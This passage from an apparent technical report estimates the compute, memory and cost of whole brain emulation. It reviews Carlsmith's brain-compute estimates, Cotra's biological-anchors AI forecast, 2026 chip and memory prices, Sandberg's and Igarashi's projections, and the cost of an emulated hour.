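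Landauer's limit therefore permits emulation at every level up to 8, and at level 9 with power equal to about 5 percent of the world's electricity. It rules out level 10, which tracks single molecules, on ordinary hardware. One simulated second at that level would take at least 1.8 × 10^24 joules, about 3,000 years of humanity's present energy use from all sources, and running the model more slowly would not reduce that. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to undo each step, could in principle use less energy. Nobody has built one that could do useful work on this scale.

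The brain also uses far more energy than the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit. It spends 0.2 picojoules per synaptic event, which at that limit would be enough to erase about 70 million bits at body temperature.

### How fast efficiency is improving

When the Green500, the efficiency ranking that accompanies the TOP500, first appeared in 2007, the leading machine performed 0.36 billion operations per joule. By November 2024 the record was 72.7 billion, according to TOP500 (2024), doubling about every 2.2 years. The record has hardly risen since, with KAIROS taking first place a year later at 73.28 billion. Günsch, in *Green500*, reports that the top ten did not change in November 2026. LineShine, the fastest machine, is less efficient, at 52 billion.

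This stall may reflect the benchmark more than chips in general. Manufacturers now design mainly for AI, which uses short number formats. A SoftBank system with recent NVIDIA chips runs 24 times faster in mixed precision than in 64-bit arithmetic, compared with 4.5 times for Fugaku, which dates from 2020. Energy per operation has probably kept falling for these short formats, and an emulation would benefit to the extent that it can solve its equations in them.

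The microcircuit results are more relevant, because they include the energy used to move data. From the V100 in 2018 to the RTX 4090 in 2023, energy per synaptic event on a single graphics processor fell more than sixfold, halving about every two years. Some of the gain came from software. Getting from 13 nanojoules to the brain's 0.2 picojoules would take another 16 halvings, or 32 years at that pace.

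Chips built only for spiking networks might close the gap sooner. *Power, Energy and Speed of Embedded and Server Multi-Cores* quotes 26 picojoules per synaptic event for IBM's TrueNorth, which would put a human brain at 2.6 kilowatts. However, it also quotes 20 nanojoules for SpiNNaker, and the 2019 team measured 30 times that for a whole machine running the microcircuit. TrueNorth also saves energy by restricting the precision of synaptic strengths, the signal delays and the behaviour of its neurons, all of which would have to match the original brain in an emulation.

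## Estimates of the compute that matches the brain's abilities

A functional estimate gives the amount of computation that would be enough to do everything a human brain can do, by any method, while an emulation estimate gives the amount needed to reproduce the mechanisms of one particular brain. A working emulation would have all the original brain's abilities, so the functional requirement can't exceed the emulation requirement, but it could be much smaller. For example, a computer can multiply two 32-bit numbers in a single operation, but for an emulated person to multiply them mentally, the entire brain model would have to run until they finished.

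The most thorough functional estimate is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith defines an ability as a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a scientific paper and producing a competent review within a week. The machine need not be conscious or preserve anyone's personal identity. He also assumes ample memory and bandwidth, which brain simulations have rarely had.

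Carlsmith looks for an amount of compute that would suffice, which may be well above the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count tells a builder how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need fewer. He uses four methods, one of them in three versions:

| Method | Calculation | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanistic | synaptic events × operations per event, plus firing decisions and learning | 10^13–10^17 |
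| Functional, from robot vision | compute for the retina's job, scaled up to the brain | 10^12–10^15 |
| Functional, from networks fitted to retinal cells | the same, with a costlier retina | 10^16–10^20 |
| Functional, from image classifiers | compute for recognising images, scaled up from the visual cortex | 10^13–3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | the brain's power ÷ the least energy that erasing a bit can take | at most about 7 × 10^21 |
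| Communication | signals between neurons × the compute that supercomputers pair with such traffic | 10^16–3 × 10^17 |

He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and sees a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These are personal judgements based mostly on the mechanistic method.

### Counting spikes and operations

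The mechanistic method models signals between cells in only as much detail as the brain's abilities seem to need. Carlsmith multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by a mean rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. He chose low rates because of the brain's limited energy supply. By one calculation he cites, firing at an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

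The low estimate is one operation per synaptic event, which adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The high estimate is 100 operations, which covers a published figure of 40 for modeling how a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds and leaves some room for mechanisms that the simple model omits. Synaptic transmission therefore needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The program also has to calculate when each neuron fires. For 10^11 neurons, the simple units used in artificial neural networks would take 10^13 FLOP/s if they updated every 10 milliseconds. Izhikevich's equations would take about 10^15 FLOP/s, and Hodgkin and Huxley's about 10^17. Carlsmith suspects that matching the brain's abilities doesn't require the Hodgkin-Huxley equations.

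Learning is one of the largest uncertainties, since nobody knows which learning rules the brain uses. A rule that changes a synapse according to the activity on both sides takes perhaps 3 to 5 operations per update. The gradient methods that train artificial networks roughly double the compute of running them. A more elaborate model gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't overwrite old ones. This might multiply the compute by 2 to 30. Growing new synapses adds little compute because it is slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 percent of dendritic spines appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per synaptic event for learning, or another 10^17 FLOP/s.

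The upper ends of the three parts' ranges add up to 3 × 10^17, but he rounds down because the inputs are so rough. He expects glia and slow chemical signals to add little. A non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron, which would be surprising if non-neuronal cells did most of the computing. The case for ignoring gap junctions is weaker, because they need updating at every time step.

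Counting parts can also greatly overestimate the compute needed. Someone who didn't understand a V100 graphics processor might count one operation per transistor per clock cycle. With 2 × 10^10 transistors and 10^9 cycles per second, that gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times less. The brain may contain similar redundancy. Recordings suggest that the activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions, so a model that tracked those ten might need far less compute than one that tracked every neuron.

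### Networks fitted to a single neuron

Carlsmith's main doubt about firing decisions concerns dendrites. In a 2020 preprint, published in a journal the following year, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The networks received the same synaptic inputs as the model and had to predict its voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond. A good match required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. By Carlsmith's count, that network performs about ten million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of activity, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. A brain with 10^11 such neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

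Most of the difficulty in imitating the detailed model came from NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the receiving cell's voltage. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed this effect, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate the model.

The size of the fitted network is a poor measure of what a neuron computes. At 1.2 million operations per second for each Hodgkin-Huxley compartment, 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s would be enough to simulate a neuron with about 17,000 compartments directly, more than the roadmap's 10,000. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that smaller networks might perform as well. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues built slowly fading memory into a model and matched the same detailed neuron with only about 8,000 trainable parameters. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, the model needs 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron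 and around 10^18 FLOP/s for a brain, a thousandth of the earlier figure.

Carlsmith also reports an argument from Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much they can compute. A point neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs at one operation each, then applies a nonlinear function that takes ten, uses 1,010 operations. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, each with its own nonlinear function, the total rises only to 1,120. A dendritic tree can't have more branching points than inputs, so branching can raise the total by at most a factor of about eleven.

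This argument assumes that the program processes every input at every step. With event-driven synapses, a neuron with 1,000 inputs at 1 Hz receives only one spike per millisecond on average, so recomputing a hundred branches each millisecond would take far more computation than updating the synapses. Dendrites could then raise the total a hundredfold or more, unless the program can also skip branches that receive no input.

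Estimates also depend on the standard of accuracy. Predicting every spike to the millisecond is closer to what emulation requires than to what is required to match the brain's abilities. In a functional model, individual spikes could differ from the brain's as long as the whole system still solved the problem.

### Scaling up from vision

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, applied it to the retina in 1988. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying signals about a small patch of the visual field. Moravec judged from his work on robot vision that detecting an edge or a movement in one patch takes about 100 calculations. Doing this for every patch ten times per second takes 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10^14 calculations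 per second for the whole brain.

Scaling by the number of neurons or synapses instead gives estimates ranging from 10^12 to 10^15, because the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the emulation roadmap, objected to scaling by volume because the retina's tissue is unusual, and preferred to count neurons.

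The retina also does more than Moravec allowed for. It adapts to different light levels, anticipates the path of moving objects and suppresses its signals during rapid eye movements. Two newer artificial networks, trained to predict the spikes of retinal cells, would need about 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling these figures up in the same ways gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence, because the extrapolation from a few cells to a whole retina is very uncertain and the networks may be larger than necessary.

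His estimate from the visual cortex starts with an image classifier that takes 10^9 operations per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images per second. He then has to guess how much of the visual cortex does comparable work (0.3 to 10 percent), which he compares to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He also has to guess how much larger the classifier would have to be to match human object recognition (10 to 1,000 times). These two guesses largely determine the result.

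### Estimates from energy and communication

In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated the brain's synaptic activity from its energy use, without counting synapses or measuring firing rates. A spike uses energy in proportion to the distance it travels along a nerve fibre, and synapses occur at a typical spacing, so the brain's power consumption limits how many synapses its spikes can reach each second. Merkle calculated about 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second, twice the top of Carlsmith's range for synaptic events.

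The limit method uses physics to estimate the most computation the brain could do. Under Landauer's limit, 20 watts at body temperature could erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second, which would allow an ideal computer about 10^21 ordinary 8-bit operations per second. This isn't a strict bound on the brain, because reversible computing could in principle do more. Carlsmith thinks the brain is unlikely to compute this way, because its tissue is warm and noisy and relies on the diffusion of chemicals.

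A stricter version is based on ATP, the molecule that fuels cells. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second. Paul Christiano, another adviser, was very confident that the brain would need at least ten of these molecules to do as much useful work as one floating-point operation. That judgement about biology, which is not a law of physics, lowers the ceiling to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

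For the communication method, AI Impacts treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step through a network of links. Supercomputers tested on a similar task have about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step they can take per second. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But engineers choose the ratio to suit their customers, and it has changed over time, so there is little reason to expect the same ratio in a brain. Carlsmith gives the method little weight.

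### Why an emulation needs more

Carlsmith's mechanistic range ends at 10^17 FLOP/s, while the roadmap's total for an emulation with spiking neurons is 10^18. Much of the difference comes from how often synapses are updated. The roadmap counts a thousand updates per synapse per second, while Carlsmith counts one only when a spike arrives, which happens at most once a second on average. If he updated every synapse each millisecond, at one operation per update, his starting estimate would be 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. An emulation with point neurons and event-driven synapses needs about 10^16 FLOP/s, which is within his range.

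The rest of the difference comes from shortcuts a functional model can take, such as merging neurons that carry the same signal or replacing a circuit with a shorter algorithm. An emulation can take these shortcuts only if the errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise and don't accumulate. It would also have to preserve skills, habits and memories that nobody has thought to test.

An emulation also needs data from a particular person's brain, which affects memory requirements more than compute. A functional model can learn and use any connection strengths that work, but an emulation has to store the ones found in that person's brain, even if it rarely updates them.

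The gap in FLOP/s between emulating the brain and matching its abilities would close if event-driven point neurons were enough for an emulation and no algorithm could match the brain with far fewer operations. It would also close, at a much higher level, if human abilities depended on details inside neurons that no shortcut could replace. The gap would widen if those details mattered only for a person's individual memories and character. An emulation that had to track chemical concentrations would need up to 10^25 FLOP/s by the roadmap's estimate, while matching the brain's abilities could still take 10^15.

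### From brain compute to dates for AI

Carlsmith's report partly informed a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Her 2020 draft, known as "biological anchors", estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system. For example, one image classifier that uses 10^10 operations to label a picture took 10^19 to train.

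Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much training would be needed. The simplest is a human lifetime. A brain that does 10^15 operations per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, does 10^24 in total. Other anchors imagine an artificial network as large as the brain and estimate its training as

training compute = FLOP/s to run the network × seconds per example × number of examples

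Suppose a network running at 10^15 FLOP/s needs 10^13 training examples, where an example is one attempt from which the network gets feedback. Training takes 10^28 operations if each example lasts a second, and 3 × 10^35 if each lasts a year because the task requires long-term planning. Cotra considered example lengths from seconds to years. Her most extreme anchor was all the computation done by animal brains over evolution, most of it in nematode worms.

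According to an explainer by Epoch AI, a research group, she gave the anchors a combined 90 percent of the weight and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She then projected how fast hardware and algorithms would improve and how fast spending would grow. The median date was in the early 2050s.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, objected that the anchors had little to do with how AI would be built. He expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, probably well before 2050. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and noted that Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress on a single paper. The blog Cold Takes defended the method as a way to bound the date without pinpointing it.

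In 2022, Cotra moved her own date to around 2040. The following year, Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which brought the model's median forward from 2053 to 2043. John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with measured growth rates, and it gave 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, traces most of the error in Cotra's forecast to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected effective compute, which is the amount of computation available multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but their efficiency tripled each year. Her main source had measured progress on an image-recognition task that was already easy, and improvement is much faster on hard tasks.

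At the time of Cotra's forecast, the most advanced model, GPT-3, had taken about 10^23 operations to train. If transformative AI needed 10^12 times as much, effective compute would reach that level in about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, but in under 12 at 10.7-fold. (Cotra's median was later still because she expected growth in spending to slow.) If training compute is proportional to the estimate of the brain's compute, raising that estimate a hundredfold delays the date by 3.6 years at the slower rate and by less than two at the faster one. An error in the growth rate therefore shifted the forecast more than a large error in the brain estimate.

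Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 have relied less on the brain and more on trends they can measure, such as effective compute and time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The AI Futures team guessed that AI would begin to improve itself seriously once its time horizon reached a few weeks to a few months. According to Astral Codex Ten, current forecasts for human-level AI range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

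### Evidence from the AI systems of 2026

Developers have built AI systems with many of the abilities that functional estimates cover, without copying a brain. The strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, that it reads or writes. A model with a trillion active parameters would therefore use 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s to write 100 tokens a second, which is much faster than a person writes. This is below Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s.

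That example supports a functional figure of 10^15 FLOP/s or less for work done in text and code. It is weaker evidence about the full range of human abilities, which includes controlling a body and learning continuously for decades. Developers may run many copies of a model on one problem. A thousand copies of the example model would together use 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, slightly above the top of the mechanistic range.

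Training leading AI models has taken much more computation than the lifetime anchor. If their training computation has grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, the rate in Crox's figures, it has reached about 2 × 10^26 operations, or 200 human lifetimes at 10^15 FLOP/s. Today's training methods may be less efficient than a child's learning, or evolution may have supplied much of what a child would otherwise have to learn.

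The success of language models makes it less plausible that high intelligence in general requires simulating the chemistry inside neurons, though a particular person's memories and temperament might still depend on that chemistry. It doesn't change the estimate of the compute needed for emulation, because a model can outperform a mathematician at proving theorems without containing any of the mathematician's memories, and its success doesn't show how many variables are needed to copy a synapse.

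## Dates and hardware prices from computing trends

Forecasters estimate when an emulation will become affordable from three numbers: the computing speed the model needs, the project's budget, and the speed that a dollar buys. The last of these has grown roughly exponentially for decades. If the decade time is the number of years price-performance takes to improve tenfold, then

year = base year + decade time × log10(required speed ÷ speed the budget buys in the base year)

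A project that can now afford only a thousandth of the computing speed it needs has to wait for three tenfold improvements in speed per dollar. If each improvement takes five years, the wait is 15 years.

### The roadmap's years

Sandberg and Bostrom applied this method to three trends. Ordinary computers delivered 2.33 million FLOP/s per dollar in 2007, with a decade time of about 6.4 years. For supercomputers, they started from Roadrunner, a 2008 machine that reached 1.026 × 10^15 FLOP/s and cost about $100 million, and used a decade time of 3.7 years. Memory per dollar had a decade time of 4.8 years. The table gives the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough hardware for each level of detail, with a correction in the last column.

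| Level | FLOP/s | Memory | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers, as printed | Supercomputers, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3. Groups of neurons | 10^15 | by 2008 | 2023 | 2008 | 2015 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2019 | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^25 | 2029 | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |
| 7. Proteome | 10^26 | 2034 | 2093 | 2048 | 2056 |
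| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 2038 | 2100 | 2052 | 2059 |
| 9. Positions of complexes | 10^30 | 2043 | 2119 | 2063 | 2070 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^43 | 2069 | 2201 | 2111 | 2118 |

Every date in the printed supercomputer column is 7.4 years too early for a budget of $1 million, although the dates are right for $100 million. The column gives 2008 as the year when $1 million would buy 10^15 FLOP/s. Roadrunner ran at that speed in 2008 but cost a hundred times as much, so at its price-performance $1 million bought about 10^13 FLOP/s. A spiking network needs 10^18 FLOP/s, which requires another 4.99 tenfold improvements. At 3.7 years per tenfold improvement, that takes 18.5 years, so $1 million would buy enough computing power in the middle of 2026.

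The column for ordinary computers agrees with its formula, but the trend behind it is uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom thought processor speed could take anywhere from 3.5 to 8.7 years to grow tenfold, which would put the spiking network between 2029 and 2062.

The supercomputer trend's decade time of 3.7 years describes the speed of the world's fastest machines, which got faster partly because they contained more and more processors. Using it as a price-performance trend assumes these machines did not become more expensive. The growth has also slowed. LineShine, the fastest machine of 2026, is about 2,100 times as fast as Roadrunner was 18 years earlier, which gives a decade time of 5.4 years.

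### What a million dollars buys

Epoch AI tracks the performance per dollar of AI chips in bit-operations per second, which are operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The average dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second at the end of 2025, up from 5.6 × 10^11 in early 2023. That is growth of 49 percent a year after inflation, or tenfold every 5.8 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave this rate in November 2026.

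This measure is based on the number format each chip handles best, which is only four bits long for the newest chips. Simulating neurons probably requires 16 or 32 bits, so the next table uses NVIDIA's ratings for two of its processors in each format. Epoch AI prices the older one, the H100, at $26,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $42,000 for the newer one, the GB300 (Blackwell Ultra).

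| $1 million buys | H100 | GB300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processors | 38 | 24 |
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 4 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^16 |
| 32-bit FLOP/s | 2.6 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 64-bit FLOP/s | 1.3 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^13 |
| Memory | 3 terabytes | 7 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth, bytes per second | 1.3 × 10^14 | 1.9 × 10^14 |

The 16-bit ratings are for matrix multiplication, so neuron equations would run more slowly. The newer chip provides less 32-bit arithmetic per dollar than the older one, and far less 64-bit arithmetic. The longer record looks better for emulation. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman) reports that 16-bit speed per chip has grown 36 percent a year, and 32-bit speed at a similar rate. But much of the recent gain has come from number formats that may have too few bits for an emulation.

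The slower of the roadmap's two compute forecasts has been accurate. Its formula for ordinary computers gives 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for $1 million at the end of 2025, almost exactly what the two chips provide in 32-bit arithmetic. The forecast also correctly predicted enough speed for level 3 by 2023.

The faster forecast's printed date for a $1 million machine capable of 10^18 FLOP/s was 2019, but no supercomputer at any price reached that speed on the standard benchmark until 2022. It is now 2026, the corrected date, and $1 million still buys only a seventeenth of the required speed in 16-bit arithmetic and about a five-hundredth in 32-bit. At Google's own purchasing cost, its TPU v6e chip delivers 2.5 times as much speed per dollar as the average AI chip, but it would still fall short by a factor of four.

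If computing speed per dollar starts at the GB300's 16-bit level and grows 49 percent a year, $1 million would buy enough computing power for a spiking network emulation in 2033 and an electrophysiological one in 2056. In 32-bit arithmetic, the dates are about 2041 and 2065. Epoch AI's margin of error for the growth rate, 36 to 66 percent a year, barely changes the 2033 date but moves the 2056 date to anywhere from 2049 to 2065. A budget of $1 billion would bring each date forward by about 17 years.

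Those prices cover processors alone. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build, and servers make up only 60 percent of its total cost of ownership.

### Memory at 2008 prices

Sandberg and Bostrom expected memory to become affordable long before computing speed did. Their date of 2019 for the 8,000 terabytes of a spiking network implies a price of about 12 cents per gigabyte. Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* gives $3,399 for 128 gigabytes, or $27 per gigabyte. Bulk prices are similar. Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026) reports that a standard memory chip sold for about $52 in October, the tenth monthly record in a row. If the chip holds 16 gigabits, that is $26 per gigabyte. (The article prints 16 gigabytes, but that would make the bulk price an eighth of the retail price.)

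At $26 per gigabyte, 8,000 terabytes cost $208 million. Demand from AI data centres is the main cause of the recent price rise. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that revenue from DRAM, ordinary working memory, rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose about 4 percent. The average price must therefore have risen about 4.5-fold.

The forecast had already failed before the shortage. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) report in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* that a 64-gigabyte kit cost $240 in September 2025, or $3.75 per gigabyte. Even at that price, a spiking network's memory would have cost $30 million. The roadmap's trend line gives $20 to $26 per gigabyte for 2008, so memory now costs about as much as it did when the roadmap appeared, without adjusting for inflation. The 50 terabytes that the roadmap listed as affordable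 for $1 million in 2008 would now cost $1.3 million.

Memory prices are unlikely to fall soon. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives quarterly forecasts that add up to a further rise of 8 to 31 percent during 2027. It also puts the 2027 price of HBM4, the fast memory stacked beside AI processors, at $3 to $5.50 per gigabit ($24 to $44 per gigabyte). Burke and colleagues argue that long-term contracts between manufacturers and their largest customers may have ended the usual cycle in which shortages lead to gluts.

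The shortage also affects large buyers. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage will take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. Ferreira's *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (2026) reports that the cost of memory-heavy server nodes has tripled. An emulation would need many such nodes because it stores so much data for each operation it performs.

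Storing 10^14 learning synapses takes 2.4 petabytes, which would cost about $62 million in ordinary memory. Storing them in the memory of graphics processors would take about 8,300 GB300s, which would cost $350 million. Those processors could perform 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about 2,000 times what a point-neuron model with event-driven synapses needs. Memory now determines the price of a machine for this kind of model, so the roadmap's compute dates are a poor guide to when anyone could afford one.

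### The spiking network limited by bandwidth

The roadmap warned that memory capacity was growing faster than memory access speed. It estimated that the delay in fetching data took 18.9 years to fall tenfold, and none of its dates allows for this slow improvement.

Bandwidth per chip has improved about 1.6-fold every two years, or tenfold every 9.8 years. Bandwidth per dollar seems to have grown at a similar pace, rising 1.7-fold from the H100 at its 2023 price to the GB300 in 2025. The table applies that rate to a spiking network with 10^14 synapses, running in real time on $1 million of GB300s or their successors.

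| When the program updates synapses | FLOP/s needed | Year by 16-bit compute | Bytes per second needed | Year by bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When a spike arrives | 10^16 | already affordable | 2.6 × 10^16 | 2047 |
| At every 0.1-millisecond step | 10^19 | 2039 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 2076 |

Bandwidth delays the event-driven model by more than two decades at this budget. With $100 million, the bandwidth would be affordable in about 2027, but the memory would not. Enough memory would cost $350 million and come with about 2.5 times the peak bandwidth needed, so memory capacity is the tighter limit for event-driven models on present chips. If the program instead reads every synapse at every step, bandwidth is the tighter limit.

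### Sandberg's simulated futures

A single trend line does not account for uncertainty about the required level of detail, the budget and the other technologies an emulation needs. To include this uncertainty, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) draws each quantity at random, calculates the arrival date, and repeats the process 100,000 times.

Each run of the program draws a level of detail from a distribution centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level. This level determines the computing requirement. The program also draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. It then fits an S-shaped curve to a random sample of historical price-performance data, so that growth eventually levels off. The hardware becomes available when the budget can first buy the required speed.

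In each simulation run, serious research on brain scanning starts at a random point within 30 years. Developing the scanning technology then takes around ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. Work on the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model starts at the same time, but its duration has a standard deviation of 30 years. The emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. If hardware were ready in 2045, scanning in 2038 and neuroscience in 2057, the emulation would arrive in 2057.

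| Hardware trend | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Runs where hardware never suffices | Runs where hardware comes last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S-curve, Koh and Magee's data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | 56% |
| S-curve, Nordhaus's data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | 32% |
| Pure exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | none | most |

The medians include only runs in which an emulation arrives. With the first dataset, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is therefore 40 percent rather than 50. With the second, the chance by 2059 is only about 25 percent, although its median is earlier. The exponential curve gives the latest dates because it follows the slower long-run trend, while the S-curves reflect the rapid growth after 2000.

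Sandberg says the results should be treated with great caution because they mostly combine his own guesses. Two of those guesses now look wrong. He left out memory because he thought it would very likely be sufficient many years before computing speed was. He also capped the budget at $1 billion, but a single large AI data centre now costs many times that. A project with $38 billion could buy a given speed about nine years earlier than one with $1 billion.

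### Igarashi's dates for mouse, marmoset and human

Jun Igarashi's *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (2025) combines trends in supercomputers with trends in classifying cell types, mapping connections and recording activity. It predicts cell-level simulations of the whole mouse brain around 2034, the whole marmoset brain around 2044, and the whole human brain probably later than 2044.

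The mouse date is plausible on hardware grounds. Igarashi co-authored the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, according to the University of Electro-Communications' announcement. That model covered about an eighth of the mouse's neurons and ran up to 32 times slower than real time. If the fastest supercomputers keep improving tenfold every 5.4 years, one could run the whole mouse brain at the same speed by about 2030 and in real time by about 2038.

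The ten-year gap between mouse and marmoset is harder to explain by hardware alone. A marmoset has about nine times as many neurons as a mouse, and supercomputers have improved ninefold in just over five years. Slow progress in measuring brains probably accounts for the rest of the gap. If every tenfold increase in neurons keeps taking about ten years, the date for humans would be in the mid-2060s.

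In *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* (2019), Igarashi and colleagues were more optimistic, expecting the exascale computers of the 2020s to run realistic spiking simulations of the whole human brain. That forecast came true for networks of point neurons with statistical wiring, with the Digital Brain and CerebroSim. The later date for humans must therefore refer to a more demanding simulation, with cells and connections based on measurements that nobody has yet made.

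### Savings from better methods

All these forecasts hold the computing requirement fixed while hardware improves. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that algorithmic shortcuts might reduce the requirement drastically, and some have. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive cuts the arithmetic for a spiking network about a thousandfold, which is equivalent to 17 years of progress in chip prices. RIKEN (2018) presented a new algorithm for the simulator NEST as a way to overcome memory limits that would have prevented exascale machines from simulating brain-sized networks.

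In AI, savings of this kind accumulate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects estimates that language-model algorithms become roughly three to four times as efficient each year. One of these estimates excludes the effect of falling hardware prices.

If emulation software also became three times as efficient each year, while chips kept improving by 49 percent, $1 million would buy enough 16-bit arithmetic for an emulation at the electrophysiology level in about eight years instead of 30. But AI developers can replace a large model with a small one that performs as well, whereas an emulation has to keep all of one brain's synapses, however efficiently its software updates them. The largest remaining reduction in compute would come from proving that a coarser level of detail is enough. Moving from electrophysiology to spiking neurons would reduce the roadmap's requirement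 10,000-fold, but only once, and experiments on brains would have to show that spiking neurons are enough.

### Whether hardware comes last

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing power and funding for large scanning facilities were most likely to hold emulation back. *What are memories made of?*, a survey of neuroscientists, suggests that respondents expected other obstacles. Their median date for the first emulation was 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Computers have been fast enough to emulate a worm for decades, so the 2045 date must mostly reflect missing data or theory. The human estimate was also very uncertain, with a 10 percent chance by 2075 and a 90 percent chance only by 2200.

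The processors for an event-driven point-neuron model would cost about $350 million, while Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost $100 billion. Checking the wiring by hand would cost even more. Experts spent 3.5 hours per neuron on a cubic millimetre of human cortex, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that a whole brain would take 300 billion hours at that rate, or about 150 million working years. AI is quickly reducing that labour, but the data would still cost far more than the computer.

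Enough GB300s to run an emulation at the level of electrophysiology, at 10^22 FLOP/s, would cost about $170 billion if 16-bit arithmetic were sufficient and $5 trillion if 32-bit arithmetic were necessary. At this level, hardware could be the last obstacle, especially if AI makes scanning and tracing much cheaper.

Whether hardware or neuroscience comes last also affects how many emulations could run at first. In Sandberg's model, if hardware comes last, $1 million buys at most one real-time emulation when the technology arrives. If neuroscience comes last, hardware will have kept getting cheaper, and the same money could buy hundreds of emulations, or billions in extreme runs of the model.

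## The cost of an emulated hour

An emulated hour is one hour of experience or work as measured inside the emulation. On rented processors it costs

cost per emulated hour = processors × price per processor-hour × slowdown factor

An emulation that runs ten times slower than real time on 1,000 processors, each rented at $3 an hour, needs 10,000 processor-hours, or $30,000, for each emulated hour. The rental price covers wear on the hardware, electricity, staff and the owner's profit, but not the one-time cost of scanning the brain.

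### What a processor-hour costs

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed rentals of NVIDIA's H100 averaged $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found hourly prices of $2.20 to $12.29 in July and a purchase price of $25,000 to $35,000.

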